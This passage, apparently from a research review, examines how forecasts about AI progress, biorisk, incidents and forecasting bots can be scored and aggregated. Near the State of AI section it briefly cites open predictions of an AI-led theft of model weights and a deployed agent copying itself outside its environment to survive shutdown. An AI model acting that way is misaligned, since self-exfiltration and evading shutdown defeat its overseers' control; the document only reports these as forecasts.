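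*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the quantitative measures in their scenario had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they considered this a worse indicator. By July 2026, with more data, they had revised the overall estimate to about 75%.

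Slowing the rest of the scenario to 65% would therefore have overcorrected. It would also have made the revenue forecast less accurate, since the scenario's $38 billion for September 2026 was already well below Anthropic's $65 billion.

Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests why a constant correction works so poorly. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra made her time-horizon forecast in a similar way. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she forecast 24 because progress might have accelerated. Errors like these come from choosing the wrong trend, so they can disappear or reverse when the trend changes or when forecasters notice the mistake, as Todd says he did by the end of 2025.

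A correction might still help if an analyst fits it to one type of question and one group of forecasters, keeps it small, and settles on it before the next questions resolve. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a survey for 2026 that covered many of the same subjects and closed in January. Its results will allow a cleaner test, because an analyst can use the 2025 errors, unchanged, to correct forecasts from a similar crowd.

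## Forecasts of safety evaluations and AI incidents

A forecaster could get every benchmark score right and still misjudge how much damage AI will do. Safety evaluations and incident databases provide outcomes more closely related to harm. Safety evaluations test whether a model could help somebody do something dangerous, and incident databases list cases in which AI has reportedly hurt people. AI Digest's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings were a small attempt to forecast evaluation results. Larger attempts have covered biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research.

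### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for 13 hypothetical findings about what language models could do, and for a world with better safeguards.

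| Assumption | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the second and third rows, the median expert gave a slightly lower risk for enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza than for doing well on a written test, even though the former sounds far more dangerous. The difference may be noise, but the experts apparently treated a good test result as about equivalent to real help.

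The test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected AI to match the top score among five teams of virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

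This works well as the answer to a forecasting question because the test is fixed, people set the standard, and the date is clear. But a median date alone is not enough to calculate a Brier score. The institute thinks AI has probably also met one more of the 13 conditions. Like other early tallies, this one does not yet include the conditions that take longest to meet.

TIME ran a headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. That follows from the survey only if the experts stand by their answers, in which case their median estimate should rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once they learn of o3's result. The institute planned to ask the same experts again to see whether their estimate had risen.

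A later survey gives some reason for doubt. After August 2025, months after o3's result, the institute asked 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event in 2028, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Their median was again 0.3%, with no sign of a fivefold jump, though the panel was different and some members may not have heard about the test.

The condition is also ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the 1.5% as the risk if AI achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes it as the risk if somebody performed the evaluation in that quarter. A result from April 2025 arguably misses the first condition, while a good model tested in early 2026 would meet the second. Most people would accept the condition as met, but a scorer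 would need a rule for deciding whether it was.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether language models help beginners at a laboratory bench, which is different from answering questions about failed experiments. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. They worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

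Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Some results also suggest that AI helped modestly. The AI group did better on the cell culture task (69% against 55%), and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

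Models can match top virologists on a test and still be of little use to a novice, partly because experts wrote the test questions in technical language. Unlike an expert, a beginner often can't ask a precise question or notice a wrong answer. The models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The AI group submitted its first orders for materials sooner, but those orders were correct no more often than the other group's. Novices also need to see some of the work done, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Lack of effort with the models explains less than one might think, since heavier users did no better at cell culture.

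So an archive should treat test scores and real assistance as separate outcomes. If it had a single question on whether AI would "reach expert level in virology" in 2025, the April test would resolve it yes, but the summer trial would suggest no. A forecaster's score would then depend on which result the organisers had in mind.

### What forecasters expected from the trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts of this trial made before its results were known. The forecasts came from the 77 forecasters mentioned above: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

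| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. The 12% forecast for the internet group may have been right, because at a true rate of 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. The forecasts for the AI group were clearly too high. If the true rate were 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million, and even at the superforecasters' 16% it would be about 0.3%.

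Forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test much later than it did, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices. Correcting for the first error by assuming faster progress everywhere would have made the second one worse.

Superforecasters were the most accurate group, but the sample is small and none of the differences between groups reached statistical significance. The ranking also depends on the question. If the aim is to predict how much AI helps, the ratio between the two columns matters more than their level. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, and the virologists' that it would raise it by a third. The observed ratio was 0.79, and the pooled estimate for the core tasks was 1.32, so the virologists came closer on both counts. Their big mistake was to overestimate beginners. (A ratio of medians isn't the same as a typical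 person's ratio, so this is only a rough comparison.)

Parry and colleagues identified the 15 panelists who predicted the trial most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median estimate of the risk of an epidemic for 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. The difference is small compared with the disagreement within the panel, where the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The accuracy ranking used 12 questions, but all of them concerned the same trial, so one surprise could have decided most of the ranking.

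Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also predicted the AI group's success rate if the trial were repeated with newer models. Their median forecast was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. But chance alone would move the result of a group of 77 by about three percentage points, so a repeat of the same size could hardly show which of most of these forecasters was more accurate.

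### Forecasts that depend on an evaluation

The biological risk survey asked what would follow if AI passed a test. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute used the same approach in a pilot on AI research, with ten superforecasters and eight people experienced in AI or in forecasting it. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. METR asked specifically whether "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

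Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. It is hard to decide what counts as the same performance when two models differ enormously. METR addressed this by imagining a panel of experts who judge the models' economic value. The forecasting question can't be resolved until someone convenes such a panel.

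| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption in the second row nearly closed the gap between the groups, and only the superforecasters changed their forecasts. An evaluation result changes people's minds only if they are unsure whether it will happen. Many participants already expected AI to beat people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench by 2027, so either group would have learned very little from that result.

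The superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about how faster progress would affect the world. The pilot asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. Even assuming a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. METR treats these medians as fragile because the pilot had 18 participants, who sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

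A forecast like the 18% gives the probability of an event A given a condition C. Organisers usually give it an ordinary Brier or log score if C occurs and annul the question if it doesn't. The forecaster can't influence C, so she still does best by stating her honest probability of A given C.

Most conditional forecasts may never be scored, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If a panel answers 50 conditional questions and each condition has a 10% chance of being met, about five forecasts will be scored. Those five won't be typical of the full set. When the conditions are AI capabilities, more of them are met if AI advances quickly, so the track record will mostly show how well people forecast when progress is fast.

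It is tempting to get around this by asking for the probability of each combination, since one of them has to occur. Say a superforecaster gives C a 20% chance and A an 18% chance if C happens. That makes 80% for no C, 3.6% for C with A, and 16.4% for C without A. If both happen, her log score is

−ln(0.036) = −ln(0.20) − ln(0.18) = 1.61 + 1.71 = 3.32

The first part scores her forecast of C, and the second scores her forecast of A given C. If C doesn't happen, she scores −ln(0.80) = 0.22, whatever she thought about A. The score then usefully tests her forecast of C, but doesn't show whether the 18% was any good.

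A condition can also take too long to settle. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert expected cybercrime losses for 2026 of $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will presumably publish the 2026 figure in 2027, but nobody will know which of the two forecasts to score until after 2030. The $6 billion difference, the forecast effect of faster AI, can never be checked against an outcome because AI progress can't be both slow and rapid.

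A conditional forecast doesn't isolate cause and effect, even if it scores well. An expert who learns that AI has matched the best virologists also learns that AI is advancing faster than she thought, and she may raise her estimate of the risk for that reason alone.

### How incidents get into a database

Forecasts of incidents avoid hypothetical conditions, but they depend on a list of incidents that someone has compiled. One such list is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue to which anyone can submit reports. Each incident has a single ID number, even if several press reports cover it.

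The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a mostly automatic alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

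1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same happening into events, and passes on the events related to AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models label each article too. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common label among them wins.
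4. Another model writes a summary and records details such as the type and severity of harm.
5. The system compares the new event with the ten most similar ones on file, and a model decides whether to merge them.

Articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event. For example, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has an entry dated December 2, 2026 about Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, although the settlement was already news in 2025.

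Six of the nine entries it listed for that day in early December were hazards. Five of the six were warnings, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction and one from the Greek prime minister to students about deepfakes. The answer to a question about the number of hazards therefore depends partly on how often prominent people talk about AI.

The OECD monitor records far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. The database listed 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2026), while the monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, according to AI News.

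### What a yearly count measures

The rise from 233 to 362 is 55%, but it doesn't follow that AI became 55% more harmful. As a rough model:

Count = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

If use grew by 25% and the share of incidents reaching the database grew by 24%, the count would rise by 55% even if each use were as dangerous as before. Data from the OECD monitor give some indication of how much this matters. Press coverage of its incidents has grown, but it has fallen as a share of all AI news.

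The count also ignores severity. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. They include a college ceremony at which an AI system reportedly skipped and misread graduates' names, and a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved. Each adds one to the total. A system that does harm on a huge scale would also add one. For example, the Grok chatbot was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to one estimate reported by TIME.

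Editors' choices also have a large effect on incident counts. After noticing reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 new incidents in the political influence category come from Kosovo. Atherton cautions readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Even a forecaster who had studied political deepfakes for years could not have predicted this cluster.

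Late additions change the totals for years that are already over. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's list, 91 happened in 2026, 41 in 2025 and 12 between 2020 and 2024, while four have no date. If Stanford HAI counted incidents by the date they happened, and did so before this batch was added, the batch would raise the 2025 total from 362 to at least 403. Four of the older incidents happened in 2024, so that year's total would rise from 233 to 237, and growth between the two years would rise from 55% to 70%.

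A question on whether the database would list more than 400 incidents for 2025 would have resolved no on the 362 figure and yes after July. Such a question therefore has to name the day when somebody will check the count, and somebody has to save a copy that day. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the figures for past years keep changing. AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a chart of how long incidents take to reach the press, which could help a forecaster estimate how many are still missing.

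A change of method further complicates the OECD's counts. In November 2024 the OECD began using language models to classify events, and it has been relabelling older entries the same way, so its earlier counts can change without any new reports. Its methodology page gives the usual number of incidents and hazards as about ten a day in one place and 30 in another, so forecasters can't be sure which baseline to use.

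Forecasting questions about types of incident require a further judgment about how to classify each incident. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how its researchers use language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries because people can no longer keep up. By this classification, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation clearly rose from 2021 to 2025. That trend would make a decent forecasting question, provided the model used for classification stayed the same until the question resolved.

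### Few incident forecasts have resolved

There are very few forecasts to score so far. There seems to be no public record of people forecasting yearly incident counts, or the mix of incident types, and being scored against the results. The record for individual events is only slightly better. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked Metaculus users whether such a disaster would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it about a 1% chance, and the question resolved no. As usual with rare events, one such result does almost nothing to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

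Questions about moderately large disasters may be more useful, because people disagree about them and the answers could arrive fairly soon. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two expert figures, as if they came from one person, gives about a 16% chance of one by 2031.

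Metaculus forecasters have put an 80% chance on an AI malfunction killing at least 100 people or doing at least $1 billion in damage before 2032. The lower damage threshold must explain much of the gap between this forecast and one that requires $100 billion in damage.

Small differences in wording can decide how such questions resolve. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Because Anthropic had already released them, the question stayed open, and anyone who had predicted almost exactly this intervention got no credit.

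### Predictions without probabilities

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has a much longer public record. Each edition makes up to ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. The report graded its 2025 predictions as two hits, five partials and three misses. Since 2018 it has graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial counts as half.

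Those percentages don't measure accuracy the way a Brier score does, because the forecasters never state how likely they think each event is. They point out that 50% isn't the right benchmark, since many of their predictions are about unusual events. As an alternative, the table shows the average Brier score they would have earned if they had given all ten of the 2025 predictions the same probability.

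| Probability for each prediction | Partials count as misses | Partials count as hits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The same record can look good or bad, depending on a belief that nobody wrote down and on how partially correct predictions are counted. State of AI Report grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of "partial" grades. According to its *AI predictions for 2027*, a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026 was graded "partial" before the November vote.

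The record has a more basic flaw for testing aggregation methods. These methods need several people's probabilities for the same event, but the report gives only a collective prediction that the event will happen, which leaves nothing to average, extremize or weight. The report also doesn't list events that its authors considered and thought unlikely, so a reader can't tell whether they are good at distinguishing what will happen from what won't.

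When published predictions lack probabilities, other people can supply them. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021) drew 30 forecasters, and the *State of AI Report* later judged four of its eight predictions true. Those verdicts resolved the question, but the forecasts covered only the total. Asking for a probability on each prediction would have produced eight scores per person.

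The nine predictions for 2027 are still open, and a panel could forecast them now. Two concern serious safety failures. In one, an AI-led cyberattack steals the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model. In the other, a deployed agent copies itself outside its environment and keeps running after the original is shut down. Another prediction is, in full, "AGI 2027." It would need clear resolution criteria before anyone could give it a useful probability.

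## Tournaments for AI forecasting systems

Human panels rarely forecast enough AI questions that have since resolved to test how best to combine their forecasts. AI forecasting systems, usually called bots, answer hundreds of questions in a season, so an analyst can use one set of questions to choose a team of bots and another to test it. Metaculus has run tournaments for bots since 2024, now under the name FutureEval. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a main contest that starts every four months and offers $50,000 in prizes. Developers' bots typically search the news, get probabilities from language models and submit them automatically.

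### Picking ten bots and testing them

In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots competed on 297 questions about subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and the price of gasoline. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their track records, answered a random third of the same questions.

1. Rank the bots by their total score on the 198 questions that the professionals didn't answer.
2. Put the top ten in a team.
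3. Combine the team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions and the average of the distributions for numeric ones.
4. Score the result on the other 99 questions against the professionals' forecasts, combined in the same way.

For a yes/no question, the score depends on the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

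A negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals give an event an 80% chance, the bots give it 79%, and it happens, the score is −1.26. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, and they couldn't look up the answers because the events hadn't happened yet. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had 90 minutes.

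Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the next season, which had 274 bots. The table shows the average score per question.

| Season | Team of bots | Score against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Best bot alone | −4.51 |
| Spring 2026 | Two to ten bots | About −2 |
| Spring 2026 | Top ten, main analysis | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | Top ten | −0.26 |
| Summer 2026 | All 274 | −12.08 |

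In spring, scores worsened as the team grew from ten bots to around 50, then levelled off. In summer, teams of 30 or more also did worse than the top ten. A score of −12.08 is about the score for giving a 71% chance to an event that happens when the professionals gave it 80%.

The results favour selecting bots by past performance and then averaging the forecasts of a few, but they don't show whether a team of three is better than a team of eight. The 95% interval for the spring team ran from −4.87 to 2.37, and Metaculus says the results are too noisy to rank team sizes up to ten. A team of four scored best, but Metaculus identified that size by trying every size on the test questions.

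Selection worked because the bots' skill lasted from one set of questions to the other. Six of the ten bots on the spring team were also among the ten best bots on the 99 test questions. If the ranking had been pure luck, fewer than one would have been expected. (Both rankings use total scores, so some of the overlap comes from bots that reliably answered every question.)

Better bots have improved scores more than better teams have. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 less than a year later. Scores from the earliest seasons are harder to compare because the "team" Metaculus chose for the last quarter of 2024 was a single bot.

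### Why more bots made the forecast worse

Averaging usually benefits from more forecasters, even mediocre ones, because their errors partly cancel out. That stops working if the extra forecasters are less skilled and also make the same mistakes as everyone else. When all the forecasters are equally good, the expected squared error of their average is

Error = v × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where v is the error of one forecaster, ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors and n is their number. The next table applies the same reasoning to an imaginary crowd of ten good bots with an error of 1 each and 90 weaker bots with an error of 2 each.

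| Crowd | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One good bot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten good bots | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Ten good and 90 weaker bots | 0.02 | 1.32 |

The 90 weaker bots improve the forecast a lot if errors are independent, but make it worse than one good bot's forecast if errors are correlated. Correlation also limits the gain from combining good bots, since four have an error of 0.78 and an infinite number would still have an error of 0.70. For most questions, FutureEval uses the median, which resists a few bad forecasts but not a majority of weak bots.

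Both conditions hold in FutureEval. To compare language models, Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots, which give the same prompt to different models, some of them old. In spring, eleven of these bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and differed only in how they searched for information. The strong bots resemble each other too. The ten highest-ranked outside developers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source entry, added the Grok model to his ensemble because its errors were less correlated with those of the other models.

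A panel of human experts may not behave this way. Its members aren't near-copies of one person or deliberately outdated, and an additional expert may know something the others don't. The evidence from human crowds is mixed. Small groups of superforecasters did very well in IARPA's tournament, but the best 30 Metaculus users never clearly beat the whole community. The bots had 198 qualifying questions, while most AI risk experts have few or no scored forecasts, so choosing the "top ten" experts would depend much more on luck. A smaller panel could still be better if experts share most of their evidence and differ greatly in skill, but the bots' results can't establish that this is true of experts.

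### Averaging and recalibrating

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tests several steps of aggregation separately. The system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, has several agents research a question independently and then combines their answers. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182 on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute maintains. Taking the mean of ten runs improved the score to 0.1140, and taking the median improved it to 0.1138, so averaging helped, but the type of average hardly mattered.

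The type of average mattered more for human forecasts on the same benchmark. For superforecasters, the median forecast scored 0.1110 and the mean 0.1123. For the general public, the median scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586. The gap was probably larger for the public because its forecasts were noisier.

Letting a language model judge the ten forecasts was worse than averaging them. A model that picked the best of the ten scored 0.1191, and one that read all ten and wrote its own forecast scored 0.1168, partly because it gave outliers too much attention. A supervisor that ran new searches to settle disagreements, and could replace the average only when it was highly confident, scored 0.1125.

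The last step is to recalibrate the combined forecast with a method called Platt scaling:

New log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

When b is zero, this is the same as extremizing by a factor of a. Alur and colleagues used a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which an earlier theoretical paper had proposed. This factor turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. They think language models need this correction because training makes the models' forecasts too cautious, so a model may output 60% when the evidence supports 85%.

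| Forecasts | How the correction was chosen | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | Fixed at √3 | 0.0064 |
| AIA Forecaster | Fitted on the same benchmark, leaving one question out | 0.0069 |
| AIA Forecaster | Fitted on a different benchmark | 0.0036 |
| Metaculus bots, yes/no questions | Fitted on two seasons of 2025 | 0.016 |
| Metaculus bots, multiple choice | Fitted on two seasons of 2025 | 0.005 |

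The last two figures come from a review of bot research that Metaculus published in May 2026. For AIA Forecaster, a correction learned on other questions gave only about half the benefit of one learned on the same benchmark, and did worse than a number fixed in advance. A correction fitted to ordinary questions will probably also lose some of its benefit when applied to questions about AI.

Recalibration can also make a contest unfair if only one side is recalibrated. The review describes a system whose score improved with recalibration from 0.0999 to 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, which put it ahead of the human crowd's 0.0952, but nobody had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts. Alur and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also recalibrating the superforecasters' forecasts, using the factor that worked best for those forecasts, 1.72, and their own system still came out ahead.

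### Adding a market price

A bot's forecast is useful alongside a market price only if it contains information that the price doesn't reflect. Alur and colleagues estimated the best weighted average of their system's forecast and the market price, then scored that average on questions they hadn't used to fit the weights.

| Questions | System | Market | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from busy markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
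| 76 from ForecastBench's market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

On the larger set, the system was less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's, at a weight of one-third, still improved on the market by about 4%. The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each sampled at five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. Leaving out one question at a time would keep four near-copies of it in the fitting set, although these could inflate the result only slightly because only one weight is fitted.

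On the smaller set, averaging the market price into the system's forecasts made them worse. The system had probably used the price already, since its score of 0.075 matches that of a version with the price in its prompt. Using the price once improved the score by about 12%, from 0.085 to 0.075, but averaging it in again gave it too much weight.

A weaker model that is given the market price may not use it well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalyzed ForecastBench and compared the institute's own baseline models with and without market prices. On an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by copying the price.

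### Have bots caught up with superforecasters?

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half are generated from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, the p-value for a difference was 0.41. Cassi AI's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

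Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, while the systems keep improving. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, although they normally rely heavily on teamwork and updating. The company argues that many of the questions test access to data more than judgment, and it suspects that some systems mostly copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for example, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

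The humans and the current systems have answered different questions, so the benchmark adjusts their scores for difficulty. On market questions, it does this by subtracting the market's Brier score. Dominus found that the human results in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters and only 57 resolved market questions. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on those questions, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on the questions it answered. That 0.005 difference is tiny for such a small sample.

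Another concern is that some system will eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who made this point, and Dominus tested a version of it. Of 527 entries, none clearly beat the market after a correction for running so many tests, and 442 were clearly worse. The 442 figure comes from a somewhat harsh comparison. Dominus describes it as being with the price in the prompt, but the adjusted score uses the price ten days later, when the forecasts were due, and the later price is more accurate (0.077 against 0.084).

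The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and says its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

FutureEval is a useful check because its professionals, who can talk to each other, answer the same questions as the bots in the same week. Their lead of 0.26 in summer was close to zero (p = 0.935). In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus for the claim that professionals were winning every season "by a large margin", which isn't true of either 2026 season. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) counted five bots in the top ten of the Metaculus Cup, an open contest between people and bots, that August. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build the bots,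 but a year earlier he had argued that bots couldn't compete.

Teams of good bots therefore seem to be about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Neither benchmark has yet compared the two groups on many questions that take years to resolve.

### Filling old gaps with hindcasts

Records of human forecasts about AI have many gaps because people skip questions and panels start late. Analysts could try to fill these gaps with hindcasts, in which a language model forecasts an old question as if the outcome were still unknown. A model could answer every AI question that Metaculus has resolved, and an analyst could score the answers the same day.

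A model tested on past events may have learned the outcomes in training, as in Douven's test, and telling it to ignore them doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 questions, telling them to ignore everything after a certain date. The models still did better on events from before the end of their training than on events they couldn't have known about. Prompts that made them reason step by step narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

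Search engines are the other source of leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.24 with clean pages and 0.10 with badly leaking ones, so leakage can make a forecaster with almost no skill look excellent. Some pages had been updated since their stated date, and others linked to newer stories in the margin.

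Search rankings can leak information about later events even when the results are limited to older pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages published before 2022. The top results are about conflict in the Middle East, which nobody would have associated with that date before the 2023 attack. A similar search for "June 18" returns ordinary pages about the day.

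Careful filtering removes most leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) found leaks in 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. At that rate, a bot that read 50 results per question would see at least one leak on about half of the questions if leaks were independent, though many would be harmless. Alur and colleagues estimated a similar rate of 1.65% for their system, and removing every suspicious forecast barely changed its Brier score (from 0.1159 to 0.1161). But some leaks remained after the removal, because the model they used to detect leaks missed some. In a manual check of 502 search records, it had found 16 leaks and missed nine.

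A valid hindcast would need at least the following:

- a model whose training, including later fine-tuning, ended before the question opened
- a saved copy of the web from that time, with a search tool that ranks pages without using later information
- a prompt, an aggregation method and a recalibration factor chosen without looking at the outcomes
- a human check of the sources behind a sample of the forecasts, especially the most confident correct ones

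The first condition rules out most of the past record on AI. Hindcasting a question from 2021 requires a model trained on nothing later, and the models of that time were poor forecasters. AI questions pose a further problem, because a model's ability to solve competition mathematics gives it some evidence of how fast AI advanced after 2021. Even a perfect hindcast would only add a machine forecast. It wouldn't recover what a missing expert would have said, so it can't help decide how much weight that expert deserves.

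### Few of the questions are known to be about AI

AI is one of 17 question categories in FutureEval. In its spring analysis, Metaculus doesn't report the number of AI questions or a separate score for them. If the categories were equally common, about six of the 99 questions in the comparison with professionals would be about AI. The published examples include whether OpenAI would file to go public and whether the US government would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. These questions are more about companies than about what AI can do.

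ForecastBench and AIA Forecaster also don't report accuracy separately for AI questions. ForecastBench's data questions come from sources on armed conflict, economics, finance and Wikipedia, so most of its AI questions must be in the half made up of market questions, which includes the Metaculus question mentioned earlier about an AI cyberattack on infrastructure. AIA Forecaster uses 1,610 market questions limited to politics, economics and technology, including AI, but reports only overall accuracy. There is therefore no separate estimate for AI questions of the gains from team selection, recalibration or market prices.

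Forecasting bots may do worse on AI questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, even as bots matched the top humans on other topics. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and in September OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Some experts Alexander consulted don't think such misses amount to a real pattern. He also reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested bots on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, which matters because many questions about AI risk are conditional.

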